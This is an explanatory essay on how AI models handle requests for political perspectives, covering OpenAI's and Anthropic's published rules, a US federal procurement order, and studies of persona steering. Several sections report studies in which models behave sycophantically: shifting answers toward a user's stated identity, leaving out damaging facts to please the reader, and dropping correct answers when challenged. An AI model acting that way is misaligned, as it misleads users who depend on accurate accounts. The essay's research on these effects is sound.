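The objective default is a user-level rule, so her explicit instruction overrides it. Under a companion rule at the same level, the model should generally fulfil requests for perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. In an OpenAI example close to the rent question, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. The approved answer makes the argument, praising human scale and street life. OpenAI marks it as a violation to refuse because the limit could keep cities from growing sustainably. But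 when a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer makes the case and also mentions the millions of deaths. So a request for one side removes the duty of balance but doesn't rule out all context, and OpenAI doesn't specify how grave a fact must be before the model should bring it up unasked.

The rule against lying still applies. OpenAI's definition includes lying by omission, or deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The 15 percent fall in rental housing from the affected San Francisco landlords is surely such information. A user who writes "leave out the other side" explicitly permits the omission. A user who asks only for an answer "from a tenants' rights perspective" permits it less clearly, and a careful model might mention the loss in a sentence. Neither wording permits invented figures, which the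 model can supply only if the user asks for them, as in OpenAI's example of a satirical article that needs fake government statistics.

Now suppose that the user writes instead: "My landlord has put my rent up again. Should our city cap rents?" She has disclosed an interest but given no instruction. The model may sound sympathetic, since tone is a guideline. Its account of what rent caps do should be the one a landlord would get. Under OpenAI's rule on sycophancy, the model shouldn't change its stance solely to agree with the user, even when she has stated an opinion outright. (Models may adapt to her anyway.)

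### What an explicit instruction makes visible

OpenAI's reason for requiring an explicit instruction works well when the user typed the request, because it appears directly above the answer. It works badly when somebody else gave the instruction. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?", and the approved answer begins with a flat no. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the override. Only the developer can see that an instruction changed the answer, and a separate rule discourages the model from hinting that hidden messages exist. In ChatGPT, OpenAI says the model must not let third parties' customization introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Users of other companies' apps are protected only by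 OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid some forms of deception.

A user who saves a custom instruction in March explicitly asking for the tenants' perspective may no longer notice the slant when she asks a neutral question about rents in October. Custom instructions presumably carry user authority, so a later instruction at the same level replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. "Give me both sides this time" would therefore override the tenants' perspective, but "Should our city cap rents?" contradicts nothing, so the old instruction still applies. OpenAI tells the model to consider the time between messages when judging whether earlier context is still relevant, but that advice concerns conversations that may have changed subject and sets no expiry date for saved preferences. The March 2026 post treats custom instructions and memory as product features that the Spec does not describe.

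The stated reason therefore fails for a user who has forgotten the setting. Her instruction was explicit, but she can no longer see the resulting shift, which was supposed to be visible to her. The product can fix this even though the rule does not. ChatGPT's list of the instructions behind a response, introduced in May 2026, helps users who think to open it. A line above the answer, such as "From the tenants' rights perspective you saved in March", would also help those who don't. People who remember their settings would find that line tedious, so it might appear only on contested questions or after a long gap.

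Presets raise a different difficulty because two of OpenAI's statements appear to conflict. OpenAI promises that customization and personalization in ChatGPT will never override any principle above the guideline level, which includes objectivity. But it also writes that it gave objectivity user authority so that people could customize the model to match preferred viewpoints. The statements are consistent if the first limits what OpenAI does on its own initiative and the second covers what users ask for. The March 2026 post favours this interpretation, since OpenAI says there that it will never use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

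This may help explain why ChatGPT's menu offers tones but no political values. OpenAI writes the presets, and tone is a guideline that it can vary freely. A preset called "Tenants' rights" would be an odd case, because OpenAI would write the slant but the user would explicitly pick it. To offer Hall's menu of personas, OpenAI would have to decide whether its authorship or the user's choice mattered.

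### Asking the public about the default

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compares the company's rules with public opinion. The study included about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal response is a matter of opinion, ranked four candidate responses to each prompt, and explained the ranking. GPT-4o wrote one of the four responses, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover different realistic opinions about how to answer.

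The participants did not read the Spec. OpenAI had a reasoning model read it and rank the same responses as the Spec would require. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, a typical participant ordered about five of the six possible pairs of the four responses the same way as the model, compared with three expected by chance. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

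The figure is agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, which is weaker than agreement with the Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranker had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. That could make the agreement look higher than it is. The company's example of a rule open to many interpretations is the very one about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI lists other limits:

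- It chose the prompts, and the sample was small and had to read English.
- Participants judged each response in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.
- OpenAI never took its final proposals back to them to check that it had understood.

The study's evidence on user choice is also limited because participants ranked finished responses and didn't set a perspective themselves. Someone might prefer a balanced answer as the general default and still want the tenants' case on request. The study also looked for preferences that the crowd shared, which is useful for writing a single default but discards the disagreements that make people want different ones.

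OpenAI writes that probably no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, that "the defaults of a model are powerful", and that later work could define several defaults reflecting different value systems. Having several defaults would change the argument about the developer's influence, because somebody would have to decide which one to give a person who never opens the settings. Choosing by country or past conversations would mean guessing at people's values, which the requirement of an explicit instruction is meant to prevent. People could choose for themselves when they signed up, but their choice would then be the kind of saved setting that people forget.

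In September 2025 OpenAI credited public input from the study for several clarifications to the Spec, including some in the part that contains the objectivity default. Its internal reviewers also considered risks that couldn't be seen in the rankings, such as large-scale political persuasion, and OpenAI set aside some of the public's proposals.

### Anthropic's default and its test of even-handedness

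Anthropic has published a similar default for Claude. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the company had rewritten Claude's system prompt, telling it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric and to use neutral terms. The prompt also asks Claude to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a view so well that its holders would accept the statement as their own. Anthropic also trained Claude not to push users to "challenge their perspectives". A user who asks for the tenants' case every week should therefore get it each time without a lecture. This respects her choice but does nothing to interrupt an echo chamber.

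*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it wants from its model, says that Claude should behave somewhat like a judge or a civil servant, who serves people across political divides and keeps their opinions on divisive issues to themselves. Claude should also be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold. Its reticence about its opinions doesn't extend to questions with clear evidence, so Claude should say that the earth is round even to someone who would rather it didn't.

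Anthropic measured even-handedness with pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of rent caps and the other for an essay against them. AI News reports 1,350 pairs across 150 political topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, research questions and humour. An automated grader scored whether the model engaged with both prompts equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether it refused.

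On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, according to Fortune, compared with 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4, all models from 2025. Because Anthropic was grading its own product with its own test, differences of two or three points among the leaders mean little, though it released the evaluation so that others could repeat it.

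The main measure suits requested perspectives well because it judges fairness by comparing the two answers. Each essay can argue its side as hard as the user likes, provided that the opposite request would get equal effort. A model that wrote a strong case for tenants and a weak one for landlords would fail, even if every sentence in both was true. However, two essays that each hide the most damaging fact about their side could match perfectly. The score for opposing perspectives partly covers this problem, but a user who has asked for one side may not want the other side in the essay. A high score can therefore mean that the model followed the request less closely.

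### Why a requested case is not a lie

Askell and colleagues apply Claude's honesty norms only to sincere assertions. The norms do not cover persuasive writing, arguing a side when the user has set the task, or answering within a framework that is clear from context. Lying is, roughly, asserting something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. A barrister who privately thinks her client is guilty does not lie in her closing speech, because everyone in court knows she is putting a case. Similarly, Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it, and a reader can always ask directly whether the teaching is true.

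OpenAI reaches nearly the same result with a different rule. Its rule against lying is a user-level default, so an explicit instruction can override it. In its note on the satirical article, OpenAI also explains that invented statistics aren't a lie where the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. The difference matters most when the instruction comes from a developer. OpenAI's approved answers include one in which a bot, on its developer's instructions, pretends not to know which model it runs on. Under a norm about sincere assertions, whether that answer was acceptable would depend on what the reader takes it to be, even if the developer had permitted it.

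In the tenants' rights answer on rents, "your city can do the same" is a recommendation from a declared standpoint. The reader should take it to mean that an advocate for tenants would recommend a rent cap. The San Francisco figures are still sincere assertions, so the honesty norms apply to them in full.

Askell and colleagues also count a false impression as deceptive if Claude creates it deliberately through selective framing or technically true statements. Selective framing is also what the user has ordered, so the same paragraph can be honest or deceptive depending on what its reader believes it to be. There are several ways in which the tenants' answer could cross over:

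- The user drops the frame and asks, "But did the number of rental homes really fall?" This is a sincere question. If the model replies only that tenants were more secure, it is using the frame to dodge.
- She pastes the answer into a briefing for the city council without a label. The councillors never asked for the tenants' side and will read it as a summary of the evidence. The model can't prevent this, but a first line that names the perspective would travel with the text.
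- She relies on the answer for a decision that depends on the missing fact. A tenant who plans to move next year, and asks how a cap would affect her search for a flat, needs to know that covered landlords may offer fewer of them.
- She doesn't know that the frame is there, because a developer set it, the system guessed it, or she saved it long ago.

In each case the reader mistakes a partisan argument for a full account. The remedy in the first and third cases is for the model to recognise a sincere question and answer it fully, and in the others it is to add a label.

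### The exception in the US rule

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set out two principles for language models that federal agencies procure. Models must be truthful when users seek facts or analysis, and they must be ideologically neutral. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". In December Russell Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which told agencies how to apply both principles. The memorandum, which prompted Hall's essay, quotes the exception without explaining it.

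"Prompted by" is fairly clear. An employee who asks for the free-market case against rent caps has prompted the judgement in the answer. "Otherwise readily accessible" is less clear. It could cover judgements that the user can call up without typing a prompt, such as through a setting or a menu, or it could cover judgements that the user can easily find out about, even if they shape every answer. A slanted default that is disclosed but not chosen by the user would be allowed only under the second reading.

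| Arrangement in a federal housing agency | If the exception requires choice | If disclosure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced default, with a free-market answer on request | Allowed | Allowed |
| Default slanted against rent caps, with its instructions posted for employees | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Default slanted against rent caps, with secret instructions | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The order directs OMB to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by being transparent about ideological judgements, for example by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. However, what a vendor discloses to an agency may not reach the end user. Vought's memorandum requires agencies to request at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way for users to send feedback. System prompts are among the additional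 items an agency may request if it thinks it needs them. A procurement officer could therefore know about a slant that the employee typing the question has no easy way to discover, and it is hard to call that slant "readily accessible to the end user".

Neither meaning fits inferred personalization well. If a model slants its answer because an employee's earlier conversations suggest that she dislikes rent caps, she hasn't prompted the judgement in any ordinary sense, and the developer may have encoded only a general tendency to give people what they seem to want, not a judgement about rents. The word "intentionally" also excludes any lean that a model picks up from its training data without the developer intending it.

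Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts for language models require compliance with the two principles, and to give employees a way to report outputs that violate them. New solicitations had to include such terms from December 2025. Agencies were to add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract. Vought also told agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum doesn't regulate what the same companies offer to the public.

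The March deadline thus changed contracts and procedures. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed any model's answers, because Vought didn't require agencies to publish their contract terms or the complaints they receive. Developers have a commercial reason to produce the evidence that agencies may request. One of Vought's examples of such evidence is a vendor's own test with pairs of prompts on political topics. Anthropic had published such a test a month before the memorandum, though the timing alone doesn't show that the order prompted it. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

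## Tests of whether models deliver the perspective requested

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to argue a side well when a user asks. To test whether a model can, researchers need a standard for what that side would say. No one can define the perfect tenants' rights answer, so researchers use surveys, which record the answers of groups such as Republicans or people on low incomes. In the usual test of steerability, researchers direct the model to answer from a surveyed group's perspective and count how often its preferred answer matches the group's most common one.

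### One survey item, step by step

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, began with 1,506 questions from the American Trends Panel, a recurring survey of US adults by the Pew Research Center. One item concerns whether there is too much or too little emphasis on encouraging girls. The most common answer among Democrats was "too little", and among Republicans "about right". The researchers used this item for training, but the test items went through the same steps:

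1. A language model rewrites the question as a message that a user might send, such as "I've been thinking about how we encourage girls these days. What's your view?" The message states no opinion and lists no options.
2. The same language model writes short replies that each argue for one option. A classifier throws out any reply that hedges or refuses.
3. The researchers compute how probable each reply is under the model they are testing, adjust for length, and convert the results into shares that add up to 1.
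4. The option with the largest share counts as the model's answer. It scores a match if it is also the group's most common answer.

In an invented example, the average log-probabilities are −2.4 for "too much", −1.9 for "too little" and −2.1 for "about right". Taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum gives shares of 25, 41 and 34 percent. The model's answer is therefore "too little", which matches Democrats but not Republicans. When the researchers direct the model to the Republican perspective, the log-probabilities become −2.4, −2.1 and −2.0, and the shares become 26, 35 and 39 percent. The model's answer is now "about right", which matches Republicans.

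The score rose from 0 to 1 although no share moved by more than six points, and a slightly smaller move would have left it at 0. The method also reduces each group to one answer per question, so a group that splits 45 to 40 is treated the same as one that splits 90 to 10. The score therefore can't measure distributional pluralism.

### A label, and two kinds of training

Zhao and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (two sizes of Qwen 2.5, plus Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3). They used three methods to condition each model on each of 13 US groups, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status, producing 156 versions.

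The simplest method was a one-line persona in the system message. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model further on replies that argue for the group's most common answer. Preference training, in this case a variant called direct preference optimization, used pairs of replies to make the group's answer more probable relative to a rejected one. The persona changes the text c, while both kinds of training change the parameters θ. Both kinds of training also used far more data than the persona, with 28,170 pairs for each political group.

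The comparison below covers only questions on which two groups, such as men and women, gave different most common answers.

| Method | Match when directed to the group | Match when directed to a different group |
|---|---|---|
| None | .291 | .291 |
| One-line persona | .302 | .282 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | .377 | .303 |
| Preference training | .406 | .280 |

The right-hand column helps test whether training simply pushed a model towards generally popular answers. If it had, a model directed to Democrats would also have matched Republicans more often. After preference training it matched them slightly less often, so the gain was specific to the target group. Still, the best method failed to match that group about three times in five, and the persona added roughly one match in every 90 questions.

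The persona line behind the .302 told the model to keep in mind that the user had a certain attribute, such as "Political leaning: Republican", but didn't ask for a Republican answer. The figure therefore doesn't show that asking for a perspective hardly works. A model that followed OpenAI's rule against changing its stance to suit the user should barely change its answers in response to such a line, and it would be right to hold steady. Zhao and colleagues treat the figure as a floor for what a label alone can do.

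### Who gains most

Equal amounts of training improved the match with Democrats more than the match with Republicans. Across all test questions, and averaged over the four models, preference training raised the match with Democrats from .405 to .534 and with Republicans from .349 to .417, roughly doubling the gap between them. The gain for Democrats was about 6 percentage points larger, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 11, and was larger in all four models.

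The results for gender don't fit the obvious explanation, which is that these models lean left by default and that training against a lean is harder than training with it. The untrained models matched men slightly better than women (.408 against .390), but preference training improved the match for women about three times as much, so the trained models matched women better (.482 against .436). Never-married people also gained more than married or partnered people, while the differences by education and income were too small to distinguish from chance.

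The one-line persona raised the match with Republicans by about 3 points and with Democrats by about 1, so it did not favour Democrats either, though differences that small may be noise. Zhao and colleagues list other possible causes but test none of them. These include how much a group's members disagree with each other and how far their answers are from the model's default. They also caution that an unequal gain is not in itself unfair, since some groups may be harder to predict.

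### Side effects on sycophancy

A model trained to give one group's opinions has, in effect, learned what one audience likes to hear. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured sycophancy, using questions that named no group and gave little or no hint of one. The trained models answered without a persona, so any shift must have come from the training.

Three of the seven measures used Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users judged that they had. An automated judge rated how warmly each model's reply validated the poster, how fully it accepted the poster's account, and how much it hedged. The other four measures used factual questions. They tracked how much accuracy a model lost when the user hinted at a wrong answer, how sensitive it was to hints in general, how often it dropped a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?", and how much net accuracy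 it lost after that challenge.

After preference training, validation and the two "Are you sure?" measures depended on the target group, while the other measures mostly followed the original model. Training towards Democrats raised validation in three of the four models, and training towards Republicans lowered it in all four, leaving the two versions about 0.3 apart on the five-point scale. But the Democrat-trained models also changed their answers less when challenged. Llama replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 18.5 percent of questions when trained towards Democrats, and on 25.3 percent when trained towards Republicans. Neither version was consistently more sycophantic, and averaging the seven measures would hide at least half of the change because shifts in opposite directions cancel.

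Some of what the judge scored as validation may not be sycophancy. In one post, a man had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital and then annoyed his supervisor over a lunch break. The Democrat-trained model's reply was that he was not the bad guy and that his employer might have staffing problems. The Republican-trained model's reply was that most workplaces have policies on time off. The two groups had given opposite answers to the most similar item in the training data, which was about cutting working hours for family reasons. Zhao and colleagues think the models were applying a view about family obligation learned in training rather than flattering the user.

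The training method also mattered. When users hinted at wrong answers, OLMo lost 11.9 points of accuracy after supervised fine-tuning and 4.2 after preference training. This is a reason to be cautious about giving each perspective its own model, since users who switched perspective on rents might also get an assistant that gives in more easily on matters of fact. The persona line had side effects too, shifting the seven measures about as far as preference training did while barely improving the match. The model could see the label in that case, so the shift may be a response to information about the user, which is the kind of sycophancy that other experiments isolate.

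All of these results come from small models that were trained once per version and tested on American survey questions. Large commercial models follow instructions much better, and a user who wants a perspective will usually write more than a label.

### Longer instructions and larger models

The clearest evidence on larger models comes from *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (May 2026), in which Bućan, Sočec and colleagues tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They replaced the system prompt with a persona of 70 to 250 words, written in the form "You believe...". The 12 personas covered four positions (economic left, economic right, social libertarian and social authoritarian), each at three intensities. Each model rated 70 political statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", ten times under each persona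 and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers.

The persona accounted for 88 percent of the variation in economic scores and 93 percent on the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition. The choice of model accounted for less than 3 percent of either. The personas' share is large partly because the test used personas that span the whole political range. The models' small share is more informative, because a model that refused to adopt the personas or stuck to its own position would have raised it. Refusals stayed near 1 percent even when the prompt explicitly permitted them.

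These models' answers shift a long way when they are told to take a perspective, but Bućan and colleagues compared the answers with the ends of the scale and not with any real group, so the results don't show whether the shift is accurate. Their personas also supply much of the answer. A model that has just read that all wealth is structural theft needs little knowledge of the left to agree with a statement in favour of redistribution. The models seem to apply stated beliefs readily, which should help users who write detailed custom instructions. The results don't show that a model can respond accurately when the instruction is only "from a socialist perspective".

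Bućan and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed about which direction models steer more easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0 is the far left, 100 is the far right, and a model's default is 35. A left-wing persona moves it to 10 and a right-wing persona moves it to 80. The model steers better to the right when measured by distance moved (45 points against 25), but better to the left when measured by distance from the target (10 points against 20). The two measures conflict only because the default is off-centre.

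*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that richer persona descriptions typically push larger models further from their default. This does not necessarily bring them closer to the people described. Similarly, telling a model not to correct the premise of a question made it more willing to agree with whatever statement it was given, which makes the portrayal more accurate if the persona would agree and less accurate if it wouldn't.

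Results in one language may not carry over to another. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measures how much a model's answers differ between a persona that favours government power and one that favours individual rights. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering in English, but its answers varied much more in other languages. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was easy to steer in every language.

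At least one study has tested commercial models against a real political standard. Bućan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Batzner and others in which six models played the leaders of German parliamentary groups and responded to 418 statements from voting advice tools. The models moved towards the positions of the party they were playing. But a wrong answer may mean that the model lacked information about the party's policies, a problem that was worst for centrist parties.

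### "You are" and "I am"

In *Greener Than Humans?*, a June 2026 study of environmental attitudes, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues compared prompts that assign the model a role with prompts in which users describe themselves. Assigning a role is close to requesting a perspective, but a self-description is not a request. They gave 31 models 17 questions from a German government survey of 2,552 adults and scored each model from 0 to 10 on affect (how strongly it expresses concern) and cognition (how it assesses environmental issues). With no role assigned, 19 of the 31 models scored higher than the average German on both.

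The researchers added eleven identities for three of the models. Six were occupations or positions: a sustainability manager, the CFO of a large corporation, an NGO worker, an economically liberal politician, a startup founder and a scientist. The other five were types of environmental attitude found in the survey: "committed", "individually sustainable", "ambivalent", "populist-opposing" and "neoliberal-opposing". According to the study's appendix, the researchers used the five attitude types only in the "I am" form, so the comparison of wordings covers only the six roles. The shift is the straight-line distance between a model's scores with the role and without it.

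| Model | Average shift with "You are a..." | Average shift with "I am a..." |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

Grok's and GPT-5.2's answers shifted more when the prompt assigned the model the role, while Claude's shifted more when the user claimed to have that role. Claude's result is the opposite of what would be expected if models are supposed to follow requests and ignore hints about who is asking. The test covered only three models and 17 questions, so the difference is worth investigating further but is not enough to rank the models.

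GPT-5.2 was the most sensitive of the three models to wording in relative terms, as its shifts were 42 percent smaller when the user claimed the role. Kunkel and colleagues conclude that the wording mattered least for GPT-5.2, because its average position was nearly the same under both wordings. However, the NGO role raises a model's scores and the liberal politician role lowers them, so these shifts cancel out in the average.

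The study also measured how closely the models matched the real positions of the five attitude types. They were off by 1.95 to 2.29 points on average, and Grok came closest. All of these prompts were written in the first person, so the figures measure how accurately a model mirrors a user who has described their opinions. Models might be more or less accurate when asked directly for a perspective.

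### Separating the judging from the choosing

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), presented at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, describes a method in which the model scores ready-made replies instead of taking on a perspective itself. The user's perspective is a list of values, each with a target between 0 and 1. The model reads a question and several replies, and scores every reply on every value, giving a reason before each score. It also receives five similar questions with scores already filled in as a guide, which makes the method "few-shot". Ordinary software then picks the reply whose scores are closest to the targets.

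For example, suppose a user sets liberty at 1 and care at 0.5, and the model scores two answers on rent caps. The first scores 0.9 for liberty and 0.3 for care, and the second scores 0.3 for liberty and 0.9 for care. Their distances from the user's settings are √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22 and √(0.7² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.81, so the user gets the first answer. If she changes her settings, the software can choose again from the same scores without rerunning the model.

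Adams and colleagues compared this with plain prompting, in which the model reads a description of the target and picks a reply itself. The figures are the percentages of questions on which each method chose the reply closest to the target according to human annotations.

| Test and model | Plain prompting | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Moral questions, Llama 3B | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Moral questions, Llama 70B | 54.8 | 58.9 |
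| Style and quality, Llama 3B | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Style and quality, Llama 70B | 57.2 | 68.4 |

Guessing would score 50 on the style and quality test, which has two replies to choose from. The scoring method leads on every test, but only by 3 or 4 points on moral questions, which are the closer parallel to a perspective on rent caps. Using a model more than 20 times larger hardly helps there. The method is also slower and can only choose among existing replies.

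When the target was a low score on every value, plain prompting did badly because the model kept choosing the kinder or more helpful reply regardless of the instructions. The scoring method did about equally well whether the target scores were all low or all high, so a model can apparently recognise low-scoring answers even if it tends not to choose them.

### Default or caricature?

When a model renders a perspective badly, the default may be showing through, or the model may be exaggerating the group into a caricature. The two faults can be written on one scale. Let d be the model's default position on some issue, g the group's real position and r the position the model gives when directed to the group. Then

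a = (r − d) / (g − d)

is 0 if the model doesn't move, 1 if it lands on the group's real position, and more than 1 if it overshoots. The diluted tenants' lens in the earlier calculation, with a default of +0.2, a target of −0.6 and a result of −0.4, has a = 0.75, a shortfall that leaves some influence with the developer even after the user has chosen.

Survey matching doesn't distinguish a model that keeps its default answer from one that exaggerates the requested perspective. On the question about encouraging girls, the real Republican answer is "about right". A Republican-directed model scores 0 whether it keeps its default, "too little", or exaggerates the Republican view by answering "too much".

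The case for the default is strongest when the prompt contains only a demographic label. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt moved one model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error, and not reliably towards the new group's real opinions. Attributes based on race had the weakest effect. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) finds no dependable benefit from demographic prompts in reward models, the scoring systems that developers use in training. Most of these models matched the target groups better without the prompt. The trouble with low targets in the experiments by Adams and colleagues also supports the default.

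Models asked for a perspective can caricature it. In 2024 Andy Liu, Mona Diab and Daniel Fried reported that models were harder to steer towards unusual combinations of views, such as a liberal who wants more military spending, and sometimes gave the stereotypical liberal position instead. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) put the same questions about green consumption to 248 Democrats, 252 Republicans and bots instructed to represent each party. Both bots gave more extreme answers than the partisans they represented. People exaggerate in this way too. Democrats in the study thought the average Republican opposed green products, when the average Republican moderately supported them. Models may have learned to exaggerate from text written by people, though the experiment doesn't test this.

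Bućan and colleagues found that different models given authoritarian personas changed their answers on much the same questions, with a correlation of 0.79. The models could share a stereotype of the authoritarian, or it could equally be that some of the statements are plainly about authority and any competent reader would change those answers. The researchers do not settle on a cause.

The two explanations seem to apply to different kinds of request. A bare label gives the model little to work with, so it mostly answers as it would have anyway. A party or an ideology has well-known positions, which the model may apply more consistently than real supporters do. If so, "answer as a tenant would" is likely to produce something near the default, while "answer as a tenants' rights activist would" is likely to produce an answer that follows the movement's positions more strictly than most activists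 do. This remains a guess that fits the results, because no single study here varies the kind of request while measuring d, g and r on the same questions.

### What matching a survey leaves out

In the tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Bućan and colleagues, the model ranks one ready-made reply above another or picks a point on a scale, and never writes an answer in the requested perspective. But users read paragraphs, in which a model can reach a group's usual conclusion for reasons the group would find foolish.

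*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) describes models trained to produce arguments that lead to a particular person's survey answers. The arguments were generally coherent, but some contained illogical or invented elements, and a model's arguments might match a person's views on one topic but not on others. On data from smartvote, a Swiss voting advice tool, a trained Llama model did clearly better for people on the left than for people in the centre or on the right.

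The score also doesn't measure what an answer omits. An answer written from a tenants' rights perspective would get the same score whether or not it acknowledged the fall in rental housing. The paired-prompt test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) comes closer to judging the writing, but automated grading has flaws too. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when Anthropic used GPT-5 to check a sample of 250 prompts, the grader sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

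A survey group also differs from a perspective. Someone who asks for the free-market case against rent caps wants the argument a good economist would make, which the most common answer among Republicans represents poorly. A more direct test would apply the Ideological Turing Test literally. Researchers would show tenants' organisers and free-market economists model answers written in their name, mixed with answers by real members of each camp, and ask which they would accept as their own. This would cost more than counting matches, and the judges might prefer a flattering version of their own side to an accurate one.

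## Tests of sycophancy when the model knows who is asking

Under OpenAI's rules, a user can override ChatGPT's objective default by writing "answer from a conservative perspective" in the custom instructions, but not by writing "I am a conservative", which only states a fact about the user. But the model receives either one as a line of text before the question, and training that rewards pleasing answers could teach it to treat the statement as a request.

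### Facts about the user in the settings box

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested this on ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They wrote four statements typical of a Republican voter, such as "I prioritize gun rights over gun control", and four typical of a Democrat, covering guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They entered one set at a time under "Anything else ChatGPT should know about you?", which is worded as a request for information rather than instructions. Then they asked eight questions in fresh chats and compared the answers with those from an account with no stated views.

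When asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes, lighter regulation and secure borders to the Republican persona, and universal education, climate action and human rights to the Democratic persona. None of the four statements mentions borders or the climate, so the model had apparently inferred these positions from the party platforms. The persona had little effect on answers to more factual questions. The news stories and scientific developments that ChatGPT picked had no clear relation to the persona, and its account of the effects of climate change was much the same for every persona.

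Storing the views in ChatGPT's memory had similar effects, but it was hard to get ChatGPT to store them. Repeating the statements ten times did not work. ChatGPT stored the Democratic persona's view of abortion only after a discussion of the reasons for it. It argued against the Republican persona's opposition to diversity programmes for 20 prompts, until the researchers typed "Remember that I oppose DEI programs." OpenAI has since rebuilt the memory feature, so these details are out of date.

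The study's main weakness is that it has only one answer to most questions in each condition, and a model's answers vary even when the condition stays the same. The researchers measured similarity by the share of distinct words that two answers had in common. The Republican persona's answers through memory and through custom instructions shared 23 percent of their words on average, while the Republican and Democratic personas' answers through memory shared 24 percent. By this measure, two answers for the same persona were no more alike than answers for opposite personas. The border-security answer is harder to attribute to chance, but the study doesn't show how often it would recur.

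In *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (2023), Lazovich gave GPT-3.5 a system message saying that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, then asked it to "tell me about" one of 149 politicians and media outlets. Lazovich repeated each prompt 100 times for each kind of user to reduce the effect of chance. Nothing told the model to tailor its answer. Lazovich scored the answers with a program that rates text as positive or negative. Senators and nearly all presidential candidates got more positive descriptions when the user shared their party. When Lazovich instead described users on a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, descriptions of senators became less positive as the political distance between user and senator grew, and the drop was larger for senators to the user's right.

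The model changed which facts it included as well as its tone. The most positive description of Donald Trump went to a Republican and left out his impeachments, while the most negative went to a Democrat and mentioned both. Lazovich picked these examples from the extremes, so they show that the model could omit a damaging fact to suit the reader, but not that it usually did.

### When identity and opinion disagree

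Neither experiment separates the group a user belongs to from the opinion she has expressed. In August 2026, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, did this with 13 models and 450 dilemmas about US policy. Each test had four steps:

1. The model gets a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air quality standards lead to 22 percent more investment in renewable energy projects and 12 percent higher compliance costs for manufacturers.
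2. The researchers add a description of the user as one of nine political types identified by the Pew Research Center, or a first-person opinion about the news item, or both, or neither.
3. The model writes up to 200 words of opinion on the item.
4. A panel of three models scores the answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The shift is the difference between this score and the score with nothing added.

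The opinions given without an identity used only evidence from the news item, so a model that moved towards one did so without new information about the policy.

All 13 models shifted towards the politics associated with the user's type, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also shifted towards a stated opinion. Models that responded more to one signal tended to respond less to the other, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Each figure below is the difference between a model's shifts in response to right-leaning and left-leaning signals.

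| Model | Gap for identity | Gap for opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
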